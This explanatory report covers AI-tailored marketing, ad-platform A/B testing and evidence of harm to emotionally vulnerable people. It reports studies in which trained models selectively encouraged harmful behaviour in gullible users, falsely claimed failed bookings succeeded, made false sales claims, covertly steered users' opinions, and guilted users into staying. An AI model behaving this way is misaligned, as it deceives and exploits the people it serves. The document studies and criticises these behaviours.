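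If the software could sort users perfectly, the lender's overall click rate would be 1.15%, compared with 1.10% for sending message B to everybody and 1.00% for sending message A. The software finds the people in distress only because sending them B produces the extra clicks. It also avoids sending B to everyone else, who dislike it and would be the most likely to complain. A reviewer who looked at a random sample of users would see message A 95 times in 100.

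### Why a platform's A/B test is not a true experiment

Unlike in the examples so far, the lender doesn't control who sees which message on a large advertising platform, even when it uses the platform's own A/B testing tool. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain the problem in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*. The tool randomly makes each user eligible for one ad or the other, but the delivery algorithm then shows each ad to the eligible users it predicts will respond to it. The people who see A may therefore differ from the people who see B, which is called divergent delivery.

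Suppose the algorithm sends A to a typical mix of users, but one in five of the people who see B are in distress. B's click rate is then 1.56%, and the lender concludes that B is 56% better than A. With the same mix of people in each arm, the gain would have been 10%. The rest of the gain came from the choice of audience. The lender cannot separate the effect of the message from the effect of the audience, because the platform reports results by broad groups such as age and gender and does not share its finer predictions about each user.

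Braun and Schwartz encountered this when they helped the City of Detroit recruit staff. They tested 14 ads on Facebook, which reached 96,150 people in three weeks. Ads for a domestic violence officer, which pictured mostly women, reached an audience that was 52.2% female, compared with 47.4% for ads with a male patrol officer in front. Emotional wording also reached a slightly higher share of women than rational wording, 50.3% against 49.2%. These differences are small, but gender was one of the few characteristics the researchers could see, and audiences that match on gender can still differ in loneliness or debt.

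Many researchers have missed this problem. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, reviewed 133 published studies that used these tools and found that most were wrongly presented as randomised experiments. An auditor can sometimes detect the problem by comparing how many views each ad received. In another part of the research on rounded corners, Google was supposed to split the views of two ads evenly, but one got 65,495 and the other 83,331. Kohavi and colleagues estimated that a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 10⁴⁶⁰ tests. An even split doesn't prove that a test was randomised, because groups of equal size can still contain different kinds of people.

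Meta researchers and academic colleagues have replied to the critics. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) say that divergent delivery is intentional and useful because it shows advertisers how an ad will do once the algorithm is delivering it normally. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time, but their data supports the critics as much as the company. They compared the two audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, and in 22% of the comparisons the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

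Some of that imbalance arose because advertisers had given the two arms different target audiences or budgets, so Burtch and colleagues looked separately at tests with matching settings. In those tests, 14.4% of the comparisons still exceeded the threshold when the advertiser had asked for conversions (purchases or sign-ups), compared with 5.1% when it had asked only for awareness. Finding likely buyers requires the algorithm to be more selective about who sees an ad, and lenders will nearly always want conversions.

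Advertisers can reduce the problem by giving both arms the same budget, bids, schedule and audience, choosing where the ads appear by hand, optimising for reach and showing each person the ad only about once. Only three of the 181,890 tests came close to this, and Burtch and colleagues found no meaningful imbalance in them. They found 17 more in two further years of records, and in those the audiences differed on a few of the less visible characteristics. Outsiders see only age and gender, so Burtch and colleagues suggest they distrust any test in which the audiences differ on either by more than 1.5 times what chance would typically produce.

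An advertiser choosing between two campaigns can reasonably rely on the platform's test result, because the same algorithm will still be choosing who sees the ads after the test. But the test mixes the effects of wording and targeting, so a reviewer can't use it to tell whether the wording of message B exploits people or the targeting does.

Meta also offers lift tests, which come closer to what a regulator needs. A lift test withholds the ad from a random group of eligible people and compares what they do next with what the other eligible people do. Burtch and colleagues checked 3,204 lift tests and found almost no imbalance between the two groups. If the lender broke down its results by financial distress, it could estimate how many distressed people took a loan that they would not have taken without the message. Running one lift test for A and another for B would not settle which wording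 is worse, however, because the algorithm may still choose a different audience for each.

An ad's wording can influence who sees it even when the advertiser selects no audience. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) had language models adapt ads to men, women, younger adults or older adults, and ran them on Meta's platforms. The adapted wording shifted delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%, although it did not generally increase engagement. They tested age and gender rather than emotional states, but if a lender writes an ad about shame and leaves the audience open, the platform may still narrow it.

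### Training the writer on clicks

Click records can also train the model that writes the next set of messages. *RELATE* (2026), a paper on advertising text, describes a two-stage approach as the most common. A system first generates many candidate texts, and developers then use feedback such as click logs to adjust the model towards the kind of text that works. Messages that succeeded with one company's customers can then influence the drafts offered to another company.

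Jiang and colleagues, who are current or former Meta employees, published the most detailed account of this in use. Meta's Text Generation tool suggests new versions of an ad that a person has written. The researchers trained a model for it, called AdLlama, in three steps:

1. They collected past ads for which an advertiser had tried several texts and kept everything else the same, including the picture and the targeting. In each pair of texts, the one with the higher click rate counted as the better. This gave about 7 million pairs.
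2. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to give the better text in each pair a higher score.
3. They had the language model write ads, scored them with the reward model and adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. Training by trial and reward like this is called reinforcement learning.

In simplified form, the third step maximises

score = predicted appeal − *β* × drift − *α* × length

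Here drift measures how far the model has moved from the researchers' starting version, and *α* and *β* are weights they choose. The two penalties are meant to keep the model from rambling or producing strange text. With too much training, the text still became repetitive or irrelevant while the score kept rising, so the researchers picked an earlier version. Like the scorer for chatbot ads, the formula leaves out the reader's welfare.

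On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with more clicks only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Part of the reason must be that the pairs are noisy. The researchers accepted texts with as few as 2,000 views, and with that few views the lender's message B would beat A only about six times in ten. But over millions of pairs, even a small tendency for one kind of text to get more clicks adds up.

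Jiang and colleagues tested AdLlama by randomly giving 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older model for ten weeks in early 2024. The older model had learned to imitate good ads and had no click data. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate 6.7% higher, or about 3.3% instead of 3.1%, though the standard error is compatible with an increase of anything from under 1% to about 13%. They also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests that they liked AdLlama's texts. Because the researchers randomised advertisers and compared their overall results, divergent delivery does not undermine this finding in the same way as an ordinary comparison of two ads. The gain may still come partly from AdLlama's texts reaching different people.

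That objection applies more strongly to the training data. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within each pair to the text, because the advertiser changed nothing else. Braun and Schwartz's work suggests that changing the text can also change who sees the ad. If so, AdLlama may have learned partly to write ads that the delivery algorithm shows to people who click a lot.

The lender's case shows how an appeal to distress could enter such a system. The pair would record that B beat A, but not that 5% of the audience made the difference, and the reward model would score B's style higher in general. The next advertiser to use the tool, perhaps a furniture shop with no interest in people's debts, might then get a suggestion that plays on embarrassment. Someone at the shop still has to select the text, which helps guard against wording that looks cruel, but that person can't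 see whose clicks led to the suggestion.

AdLlama learned from a single batch of old data and wrote ads for general audiences. Jiang and colleagues suggest that later versions could learn continuously from the results of their own ads, and that the method would suit personalised emails and customer service chatbots. In those settings, the model would also have information about the individual it was writing to.

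### What such training can teach a model

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied that situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama 3, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it further to win approval from simulated users. Another language model played the users and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again.

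At first every simulated user approved of being encouraged, and the chatbot soon learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made the test more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The background descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged the 2% and gave sensible advice to almost everyone else. The same thing happened when the two groups differed in other ways.

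Like the lender's system for matching messages to people, the model gains by treating different users differently. If it treated everyone alike, it would have to give up the approval of either the 2% or the 98%, but by telling them apart it can get both. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed the change because the model misbehaved only with a particular kind of user.

Two remedies did little or made things worse. Adding safety examples, even until they made up three-quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In a travel-booking setting, though, the filtered model learned to talk customers out of booking, a subtler fault than that of the unfiltered model, which had learned to claim that failed bookings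 had gone through.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning pitch. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. A separate model checked the pitches against the product descriptions for false claims. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the listing did not mention silicone.

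The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. "Sales" here means how often simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's, and the increase is 6.3 percentage points above an even split. The 14.0% is a relative rise, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The detailed results show that the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised deception by 14.0% gained 5.9 points in sales, and the one that gained 6.3 points raised deception by 5.7%.

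The 14.0% rise is weak evidence by itself, because El and Zou ran the check three times and in two of those runs the trained and untrained models had exactly the same rate of false claims. The wider pattern is more convincing. False claims in sales pitches increased in all eight combinations of two models, two training methods and two kinds of simulated audience. The largest absolute increase was from 2.44% to 3.58%. More false claims did not always come with more sales, though. With one audience, Qwen made more false claims and gained almost nothing in sales.

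Both studies used simulated users, which limits what they can show. A language model playing a customer can't be ashamed of a debt, lose money or tell a friend that the product was disappointing. It may also choose certain pitches just because they resemble its own style. El and Zou acknowledge that real buyers might recognize a false claim and punish the seller, which would weaken the incentive to deceive. Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some simulated users would reward harmful advice. They showed that a model can find and target such users, but not how many such people exist or how readily a real chatbot would identify them.

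In an updated version of their paper, El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the advantage the simulation had predicted. The gain in appeal therefore held for real people, at least when they stated a preference without spending money. Williams and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with real users, which they thought would be expensive and possibly unethical. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and programming questions.

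None of this shows that a model trained on real clicks has learned to single out vulnerable customers. Jiang and colleagues had data on real clicks, but they reported only clicks, views and the number of ads and versions created. Meta could investigate this with the kind of records it used for AdLlama. It could have the old and new models rewrite the same loan adverts, count how often each model brings up shame or fear, and check which users click on those versions.

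## How much tailoring by AI adds to persuasion

An agency that tells the lender its AI "personalises persuasion" may be making three claims, and each needs its own test. The first is that AI copy persuades, which the lender could test by running an LLM's advert against a copywriter's. The second is that tailoring adds to the effect, which it could test by running an AI advert fitted to the reader against the best AI advert written for everybody. The third is that tailoring to an emotional vulnerability adds more, which it could test by running an appeal to the reader's shame about debt, such as message B, against an advert tailored to something harmless, such as a love of hiking. Researchers have decent evidence on AI copy, mixed evidence on tailoring and almost none on tailoring to vulnerabilities.

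### How good AI copy is without tailoring

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 800 people in the United States two adverts each for an invented phone, one made by people and one by AI. Both adverts used the same persuasion technique, and neither used any information about the viewer. Overall, 59.1% preferred the AI advert. This preference was strongest when the adverts appealed to expert authority (63.0%) or to the phone's popularity (62.5%). When the adverts stressed that time was running out, participants were about evenly split, and their comments showed a general distrust of urgency. The experiment used only one pair of adverts for each technique, so the results may depend heavily on those particular adverts.

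In two experiments reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), 658 and 642 participants each read six short posts from cancer charities and divided a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, posts by GPT-4.5 each received 14.2% of the bonus on average, compared with 12.7% for posts by people with academic training in behavioural science. In the second, the human writers were members of the public competing for a prize, and GPT-4.5's posts received 13.3%, compared with 10.5% for theirs. Neither experiment tested posts by professional fundraisers.

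An LLM therefore seems to write short appeals at least as well as most people a small company could ask. The lender would get that benefit by sending everyone the same good advert, so an agency shouldn't count it as a benefit of tailoring.

### Personality targeting, from Facebook Likes to ChatGPT

The best-known evidence that tailoring ads increases sales comes from a study that predates ChatGPT, *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to women on Facebook. Advertisers couldn't select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by the pages they had "liked". They counted someone who liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverted and someone who liked "Stargate" as introverted. Both audiences saw some ads meant for extraverts and some meant for introverts.

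The campaign reached 3.13 million people and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an ad that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw the opposite kind. That is about 15 purchases per 100,000 people instead of 10.

Comparing a tailored ad with a mismatched one overstates the benefit of tailoring, because a company that doesn't tailor would send everybody the same reasonable ad. In another experiment, Matz and colleagues compared a tailored advertising line for a puzzle game with the company's usual one. The tailored line led to about 15% more installations.

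Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not shown the ads at random. Its algorithm influenced who saw each ad, so the matched and mismatched ads may have reached different kinds of women. Matz and colleagues replied that the algorithm was highly unlikely to explain their results. Both sides have a point, but the whole effect was five buyers in 100,000, so even a slight difference between the audiences could account for much of it.

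In 2024, Matz and new co-authors had ChatGPT write the tailored messages. They ran seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total, on products such as phones and trainers and on causes such as climate action. Tailoring helped in 30 of 33 tests, and the effect was statistically significant in 20 of those. In the final study, ChatGPT wrote an advert for a weekend in Rome to suit each participant's most distinctive personality trait. People who saw their own version said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one.

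However, the same method brought no clear gain for Nike trainers, and nobody in any of the studies bought anything. When each participant saw only one message on a subject, as usually happens in real life, a matching message still earned better ratings but did not significantly raise the amount people said they would pay.

### Newer tests of written adverts

Meguellati and colleagues also tested tailoring in an earlier experiment with 400 people and the older model GPT-3.5. The model wrote a one-line phone advert for people high in openness, the trait of enjoying new ideas and experiences. Participants with that trait rated it 4.14 out of 5 on average, and other participants rated it 3.71. But both groups saw the same advert, and people who enjoy new things may simply like adverts for new phones more, tailored or not.

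El Fraihi and colleagues, whose adapted ads shifted Meta's delivery, also measured how people responded. They used language models to advertise a travel article from *The Guardian* to men, women, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. Each group saw five versions over three days: a picture with no text, a picture with untailored text, and three with tailored text. The tailored texts imitated the way the group talks, brought in themes associated with it, or emphasised the parts of the article most likely to interest it. None of the three significantly increased likes, shares, comments and saves. Among people aged 55 or over, imitating their way of talking reduced engagement to 14%, compared with 19% for the untailored text.

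The tests show what an advertiser can expect from this sort of tailoring in ordinary use. They don't isolate the effect of the wording on a given reader, because Meta's algorithm chose who saw each version. They also provide little evidence about a campaign like the lender's, because El Fraihi and colleagues used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and tailored the ads only to age or gender. Clicking "like" on a travel article is also a much smaller decision than taking out a loan.

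The tests were also small, with each version reaching about 500 to 800 people in each group. By the sample-size rule the lender used for its A/B test, a test that size can reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more. Across all four groups, engagement was about 21% for the untailored text and between 21% and 23% for the tailored versions, so a modest benefit is still possible.

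Caffier and colleagues found that tailoring increased donations in one of their two experiments. GPT-4.5 and human writers tailored charity posts to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, tailored posts each raised 13.7% of a ten-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. Six charities were competing for the same bonus, so some of that gain may have come at the others' expense.

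Tailoring can also backfire when the sender is wrong about who the reader is. Caffier and colleagues showed each participant six posts, two of which were written for someone unlike them. For instance, an older, right-wing, religious man saw posts meant for a young, left-wing, non-religious woman. In both experiments, participants rated the AI's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones.

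*The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) pooled 41 studies that inferred personality from people's digital traces, tailored messages to personality, or did both. The traces predicted only about 5% of the variation in personality, and tailored messages had negligible effects on behaviour. Once Perla and colleagues allowed for flaws in the studies, the effect of the whole process, from data to purchase, was close to zero. Wrong guesses about people's personalities help explain this result.

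Suppose, as an invented example, that an advertiser can predict 5% of the variation in a trait. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, which puts roughly 57 people in 100 in the correct half of the population. If a matching advert raises sales by 10% and a mismatched one lowers them by 10%, the overall increase is 1.4%. The advertiser would have trouble detecting an increase that small, let alone recovering the cost of the data.

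A meta-analysis by Yeo, Chu and Li is more favourable to tailoring. According to MediaCat's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*, it examined 114 results from experiments on personalised advertising in general and found a slight advantage, with no sign that disappointing results had gone unpublished. Both meta-analyses could be right if tailoring makes people like an advert a little more but does little to change what they do.

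### Ratings, clicks and purchases

Whether tailoring appears to work can depend on what researchers measure. Ratings are cheap to collect, but participants lose nothing if they misjudge their own reactions. El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed 800 people from the same four groups about the ads they had run on Meta. Men, women and younger adults all said they preferred the untailored text, but it did no better on Meta than the tailored versions. Older participants thought their peers would like the ad that imitated older people's way of talking, the only version that had clearly put older users off.

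Clicks can also understate the effect of tailoring. In the beauty campaign, matching had no effect on clicks but was associated with more purchases. If Matz and colleagues had measured only clicks, they would have concluded that tailoring didn't work. The lender could instead overestimate the effect of tailoring, since many people might click on message B out of curiosity and leave when they see the interest rate.

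Purchases are a more relevant measure, but they are so rare that a study needs an enormous audience. In practice, that means using a platform whose algorithm decides who sees each ad, which prevents proper randomisation. Small experiments can randomise properly, but they mostly measure opinions or decisions about very small sums of money. So far, no study seems to have combined random assignment, AI tailoring and a purchase that a customer could regret.

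Tailoring may save advertisers money even if it doesn't persuade anyone. In most of the groups that El Fraihi and colleagues tested, each like or comment cost slightly less with a tailored ad than with an untailored one. For younger adults, the cheapest tailored version cost €0.10 per response, compared with €0.13 for the untailored ad. A company watching its costs might therefore keep tailoring its ads and collecting the data this requires.

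### When the advert can talk back

*The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a 2026 review, classifies studies by the personal information they use, the complexity of the tailoring and how the message reaches people. Most tests so far are simple, using one trait or a few demographic facts and a fixed text. A chatbot can adapt to a person even without a profile of them, by answering objections as they raise them.

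AI looks most persuasive in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policy positions in text chats. On a 100-point scale, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

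AI's advantage in the debates seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI also beat its human rivals in 45 of the 49 groups of participants examined, so a system that persuades with facts has less need for information about its audience.

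Salvi and colleagues (2025) got a more worrying result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They gave GPT-4 basic facts about its opponent in a debate, such as age and gender. When the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 beat its human opponent almost two-thirds of the time. Without those facts it had no clear advantage over people, which suggests that the tailoring helped.

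Other researchers have found smaller gains from tailoring. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues found that AI messages changed people's minds, but tailored ones did only modestly better than a good generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025, after testing 19 models, that how developers trained and instructed a model affected its persuasiveness more than whether it had personal information.

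Participants in all these experiments were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant that 3,160 Americans used for several weeks before the experiment began, many after importing their preferences from another AI. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and, at the end, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

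The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread). The open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the secret campaign would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Much of the difference arose because basic income seldom came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added news stories and prompts to steer people towards economics, 40% of the targeted participants never had a conversation that mentioned it. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them was still only about 0.06 standard deviations. But they had heard only a few passing remarks over eight weeks, which is hardly comparable to a conversation devoted to the subject.

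A smaller test in the same project is more relevant to marketing. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had secretly told to take a positive view with some people and a balanced one with others. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden influence can therefore change opinions, and part of the change can last, once people are discussing the relevant subject. A lender's chatbot wouldn't need to wait for the subject to come up, since anyone who contacts it has already mentioned money. So has a man who asks a general assistant how to tell his wife about a credit card.

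### Is the danger large or overstated?

People who think the danger is large usually point to scale. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, warns of a "manipulation machine" that could target each person's "unique vulnerabilities" without human involvement. They found that political ads tailored to personality were more effective than untailored ones, and showed that software could write and check such ads in large numbers. When each extra message costs almost nothing, an effect too small to notice in one person can still be worthwhile across many. In the beauty campaign, the matched ads brought in about 84 more orders than they would have at the mismatched ads' rate. The same number of extra loans to people who couldn't afford them would be a serious harm.

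People who think the danger is large can also argue that the experiments understate it. Matz and colleagues guessed each woman's personality from a single Like, and most tests of AI tailoring used models that are well out of date. Someone who confides in a chatbot gives it far better information than a Like, which would remove much of the guesswork that Perla and colleagues found greatly reduced the effect of tailoring.

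However, the gains from tailoring have tended to shrink as tests became more realistic. Tailored adverts did well when people rated them and less well when people had to say what they would pay, and they made no clear difference to engagement on Meta. Better models may not change this much, because they also improve the generic adverts that tailored ones have to beat. Many of the strongest claims for tailoring come from companies that sell it. Velez and colleagues also point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into the long, open conversations that persuade best.

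Sceptics of tailoring have the stronger case when written adverts are aimed at ordinary personality traits or demographic groups. A regulator who assumes that such tailoring controls people has probably accepted an advertising agency's sales claims.

But nearly all these results are averages and, like the lender's overall click rate, they can hide a strong effect on a few people. Tailoring works only if people differ in what persuades them, and researchers disagree about how much they do. If the lender tested messages A and B on only 600 people each, about 30 in each group would be in distress, and message B would get about one more click from them than message A. The lender would report that tailoring had no effect, which would be true for most of its audience but not for the people in distress.

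### The missing test of emotional vulnerability

None of these studies tailored a message to grief, loneliness, shame or fear about money. The closest test was in the other half of Meguellati and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, which included a phone advert for people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions. Those people rated their likelihood of buying the phone lower than other viewers did (3.77 against 4.15 out of 5), although the difference could easily be due to chance. A human-written advert had a similar result. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people may become more cautious when an advert touches on their anxieties.

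The experiment can't show that this is generally true, though it would be reassuring if it were. People who worry a lot may give lower scores to any advert. Neuroticism is also a lasting trait, whereas worry about rent due on Friday is temporary. And a new phone does little to relieve anxiety, while message B offers relief from the feeling it provokes.

Other researchers have avoided the subject. Matz and her co-authors left neuroticism out of the 2024 ChatGPT studies because a calming message appeals to calm and anxious people alike, which makes any effect of matching hard to detect. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky wrote about vulnerabilities but tested personality. In 2017, Matz and colleagues warned about casino adverts aimed at people prone to gambling addiction, but used ordinary consumer products in their own experiments because these raised fewer ethical problems. Their caution is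 understandable, because testing directly whether appeals to shame sell loans means offering loans to people who are ashamed.

The free debt-advice service imagined earlier could test this more safely. It could recruit people in debt, some who say they are embarrassed by what they owe and some who are not, and send each person one of two letters at random. One letter would address the embarrassment and the other would simply describe the service. If many more of the embarrassed people sought advice after getting the first letter than after getting the second, but the choice of letter made little difference to the rest, tailoring to the vulnerability would have worked, and the people it worked on would have received free advice. The service would need to send the letters itself, by post or email, so that no delivery algorithm could choose the readers.

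## Evidence of harm to emotionally vulnerable people

A marketing message that sells more loans than another to people ashamed of their debts hasn't necessarily harmed them, since some will have avoided a more expensive loan. To show harm, researchers need evidence of a bad outcome, such as regret, a refund request, new debt, a relapse or a worse score on a clinical questionnaire. They also need a comparison group, because people in financial distress miss payments whatever ads they see.

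The lender could arrange this with a lift test that tracks debts as well as sales. Suppose it runs the test on 20,000 people in distress and withholds message B from half of them. A year later, 900 of those who could have seen the message are behind on a debt, compared with 800 of the others. A gap that wide would rarely occur by chance, so message B probably put about 100 extra people into arrears. The lender would also have to count debts owed to other companies, since some borrowers will have used its loan to pay those off. Complaints would be a poor substitute for this test, because people who are ashamed of a debt may not complain about it.

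### Gambling marketing

The best evidence of harm comes from a randomised experiment on gambling, *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 227 Australians who regularly bet on sports and races. Just over half scored in the moderate-risk or problem range of a standard questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to opt out of all emails, texts and app notifications from their betting companies and send proof. The rest kept receiving offers, and everyone answered a survey every 48 hours for two weeks.

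The opt-out group placed 23% fewer bets, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms from gambling. Randomisation matters because betting companies may send the most offers to the people who bet the most, in which case a correlation between offers and losses would show little about the offers' effect.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Participants reported their own betting and knew which group they were in, and opting out may itself have felt like a resolution to cut down. All of them had agreed in principle to opt out, so gamblers who enjoy the offers might respond differently. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the benefit lasts.

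In the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm*, Rockloff calls the result "clear evidence" of harm and says it strengthens the case for tighter regulation and potentially a ban. Regulators should take the figures from the paper itself, because the NSW Government's *New research on wagering marketing and its impact on gambling harm* turns them into shares of people, changing "23% fewer bets" to 23% of people placing fewer bets. The same summary says inducements such as bonus bets carried the greatest risk of harm.

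Rockloff and colleagues compared direct marketing with no direct marketing, so their experiment can't show whether offers written by AI or targeted at problem gamblers do more harm than ordinary ones.

### Weight-loss advertising and eating disorders

The evidence on eating disorders is mostly self-reported. Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022), in *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, interviewed 21 adults with histories of dieting, unhealthy body stigma or disordered eating. One described an advertiser's quiz that asked when she had last been at her ideal weight. It made her feel ashamed, and she thought a similar ad had led her to take up intermittent fasting. Another was too young to buy the rapid weight-loss pills she saw advertised, so an older friend bought them for her, and they made her ill. A 25-year-old felt that advertisers were still using what she had looked up at 15, when her eating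 disorder was at its worst.

These accounts show how an ad could cause harm, but not how often it happens. Gak and colleagues recruited mainly from Reddit groups that oppose dieting and had already discussed such ads. This was reasonable, since people may not notice a small harm that repeats daily, but it meant that many participants already had an explanation in mind. The theory that the ads targeted their disorders came from the participants themselves. Gak and colleagues say they do not see the relationship between the ads and disordered eating as causal.

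Later surveys are larger but have the same weakness. In April 2026, the American eating disorder charity NEDA surveyed 2,344 people with an eating disorder. According to its report, *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* (2026), 82% said they had restricted food, binged or purged after seeing body-focused content on social media. Elsewhere, NEDA gives 82% as the share for whom social media had triggered eating disorder "thoughts or behaviors", a weaker claim. The respondents were volunteers, and most of the content was not advertising.

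Respondents to NEDA's survey raised GLP-1 drugs, the class of weight-loss medicine that includes Ozempic, without being asked about them. Some said they couldn't get rid of before-and-after ads, and several clinicians linked the advertising directly to worse eating behaviour in their clients. In a smaller British survey, Beat's *Recovery in a disordered world*, 64% of 182 people with experience of eating disorders felt that harmful ads targeted them personally.

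People with eating disorders seem more likely than others to use GLP-1 drugs. The Medical Republic's *GLP-1 RAs being used to sustain eating disorders* reports on 436 Americans with eating disorders. Of these, 32.1% had taken one of the drugs, compared with an estimated 15% of American adults, and 10.1% had misused one. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority found about 900 social media ads in a year that broke the rules by promoting prescription-only medicines, according to Pharmacy Business. Neither finding shows that ads led anyone with an eating disorder to the drugs.

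### Who sees scams and other problematic ads

For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues recorded the ads that 132 American users each saw on their computers over three months. People sorted 32,587 of the ads by hand. The researchers called an ad problematic if it was deceptive, was clickbait, appeared to break Facebook's rules or concerned a sensitive subject such as loans, gambling or weight loss. Participants disliked all four kinds more than ordinary ads.

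Problematic ads made up about 12% of the ads participants saw on average, but some people saw far more of them than others. Of the 132 participants, 36 accounted for 80% of the views of deceptive ads, compared with 60 for ordinary ads. The share of problematic ads was 5.1 percentage points higher for people born before 1980 than for younger participants. For deceptive ads alone, the gap was about one point.

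Advertisers caused some of the age gap in problematic ads by choosing older audiences. But when Ali and colleagues looked only at ads that any American adult could have received, the gap was still 7.7 points, so Facebook's delivery algorithm must also have contributed.

Ali and colleagues measured what people saw but not whether anyone lost money. Their categories are also so broad that Messages A and B would both count as problematic just because they advertise a loan. Being over 40 is not an emotional vulnerability, and the study doesn't show whether the 36 people were unusually lonely, worried or short of money.

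*From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used 56 automated TikTok accounts, some of them on phones costing from $80 to about $1,000, with phone price as a proxy for income. About 30% of the 80,000 videos were ads. The study found some evidence that the most expensive phones received fewer ads and the cheapest received bigger discounts. Automated accounts can't show whether such discounts help poor customers or tempt them into buying things they can't afford.

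### Companion chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports how six of these apps responded when a user tried to leave. In 200 conversations per app, software playing the user exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers judged whether each reply applied emotional pressure. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at news the user would miss, and a few described physically holding the user back.

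PolyBuzz applied such pressure in 59% of its replies to goodbyes, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; the figure for all 1,200 goodbyes is 31%. The companies may not have planned these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may have been designed to be possessive.

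To test whether manipulative replies keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion responded with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on replies from companion apps. After the neutral goodbye, people stayed 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. They stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages after "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and stayed 42 seconds after "I exist solely for you".

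People stayed out of curiosity or to object, not for enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

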